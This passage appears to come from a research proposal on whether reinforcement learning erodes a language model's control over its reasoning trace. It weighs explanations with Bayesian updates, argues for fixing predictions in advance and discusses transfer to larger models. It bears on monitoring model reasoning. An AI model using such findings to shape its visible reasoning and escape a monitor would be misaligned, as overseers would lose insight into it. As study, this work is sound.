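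Now suppose that banning the stock opening restores most of the lost control, and that this result has a probability of 0.8 under the opening explanation, 0.2 under drift and under selection, and 0.1 under length. The probability of the opening explanation rises to about 66%, while drift and selection fall to 16% each and length falls to about 1%. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the test results are independent once the cause is known. A flaw in the scoring program that affected both tests would make the researcher too confident.

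### Why fix the predictions beforehand?

Almost any result of the opening test would fit one version of drift or the other, so the test can't count against drift unless researchers choose a version in advance. They should also decide in advance on the instructions, the scoring rules, the accuracy at which they will compare runs and the size of effect that would matter.

The number of comparisons is another reason. The study estimates seven effects (three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction). Reporting them separately for suppression, addition and style instructions gives 21 comparisons. At the 5% level, about one of those would look significant by chance even if no intervention had any effect.

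Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested whether RL could teach a model to reason in English about a Greek question when told to, and they set their criteria before training began. A rise in compliance of less than 5 points would count as no effect. They would call the behaviour trainable only if compliance rose by at least 15 points, to at least 60%, without a loss of obedience in the opposite direction. With a reward for obeying, compliance rose from 44.8% to 53.9%. They reported that obedience responded to the reward but did not meet the criteria for trainable. Without criteria set in advance, they could easily have presented the 9-point gain as a success.

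Another of their runs rewarded correct, properly formatted and finished answers, but not compliance with instructions. A fifth of its prompts specified the language of the trace, so selection could have acted directly on compliance. Compliance rose slightly, to 48.8%, while it stayed at 44.1% in a run with random rewards. Neither drift nor selection predicts a rise. This evidence is useful but limited to one short run per reward, one model and one kind of instruction, and the runs weren't matched by KL divergence.

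### Results that would stay ambiguous

If control barely fell in the runs without any intervention, dividing the interventions' effects by that small loss would produce large, meaningless shares. The results would then show only that this amount of RL did little to reduce this model's control.

If control fell but none of the interventions helped, the KL penalty might have been too weak or might have constrained the wrong prompts. The loss of control might also come from the opening of the reasoning trace, which a penalty on the whole trace hardly protects. Testing the opening intervention on all 24 finished models would help distinguish these explanations and would require no further training.

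If a KL penalty preserved control but also shortened traces, the result would fit both the drift and the length explanations. Combining the penalty with a length limit helps to separate them. If the penalty still protects control when the limit makes traces equally short with and without the penalty, it must work through something other than length. If it adds no protection under the limit, length becomes the more likely reason for its effect.

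### Would the results carry over to larger models?

Small models may start with too little control over their reasoning text for RL to reduce it much. Nishimura-Gasparian found that larger models generally followed instructions about their reasoning text better on both benchmarks, so the same RL could reduce control more in a large model. The side effects of an intervention can also change with model size. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, the penalty that stabilised failure reports lowered task performance in models with 1.5 billion parameters but slightly raised the share of problems solved by those with 7 billion.

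Models of similar size can also respond differently to similar training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied nearly the same SFT recipe to four models that each use 3.6 to 4 billion parameters per token. When told to reason in English about Greek questions, the trained models complied 62.5%, 44.8%, 0% and 0% of the time. A result from Olmo 3 might therefore not hold even for another model of the same size, so the study needs a second model family as well as a larger model.

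The order of the interventions is more likely to carry over to larger models than their exact shares of the loss. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, three ways of filtering the training tests affected resource-limit failures in the same pattern at 7 and 32 billion parameters. A sensible follow-up would repeat two runs at 32 billion parameters, one without interventions and one with the most protective combination, using several seeds for each. If the protection disappeared at that size, the shares from the small model would be a poor guide to frontier systems.
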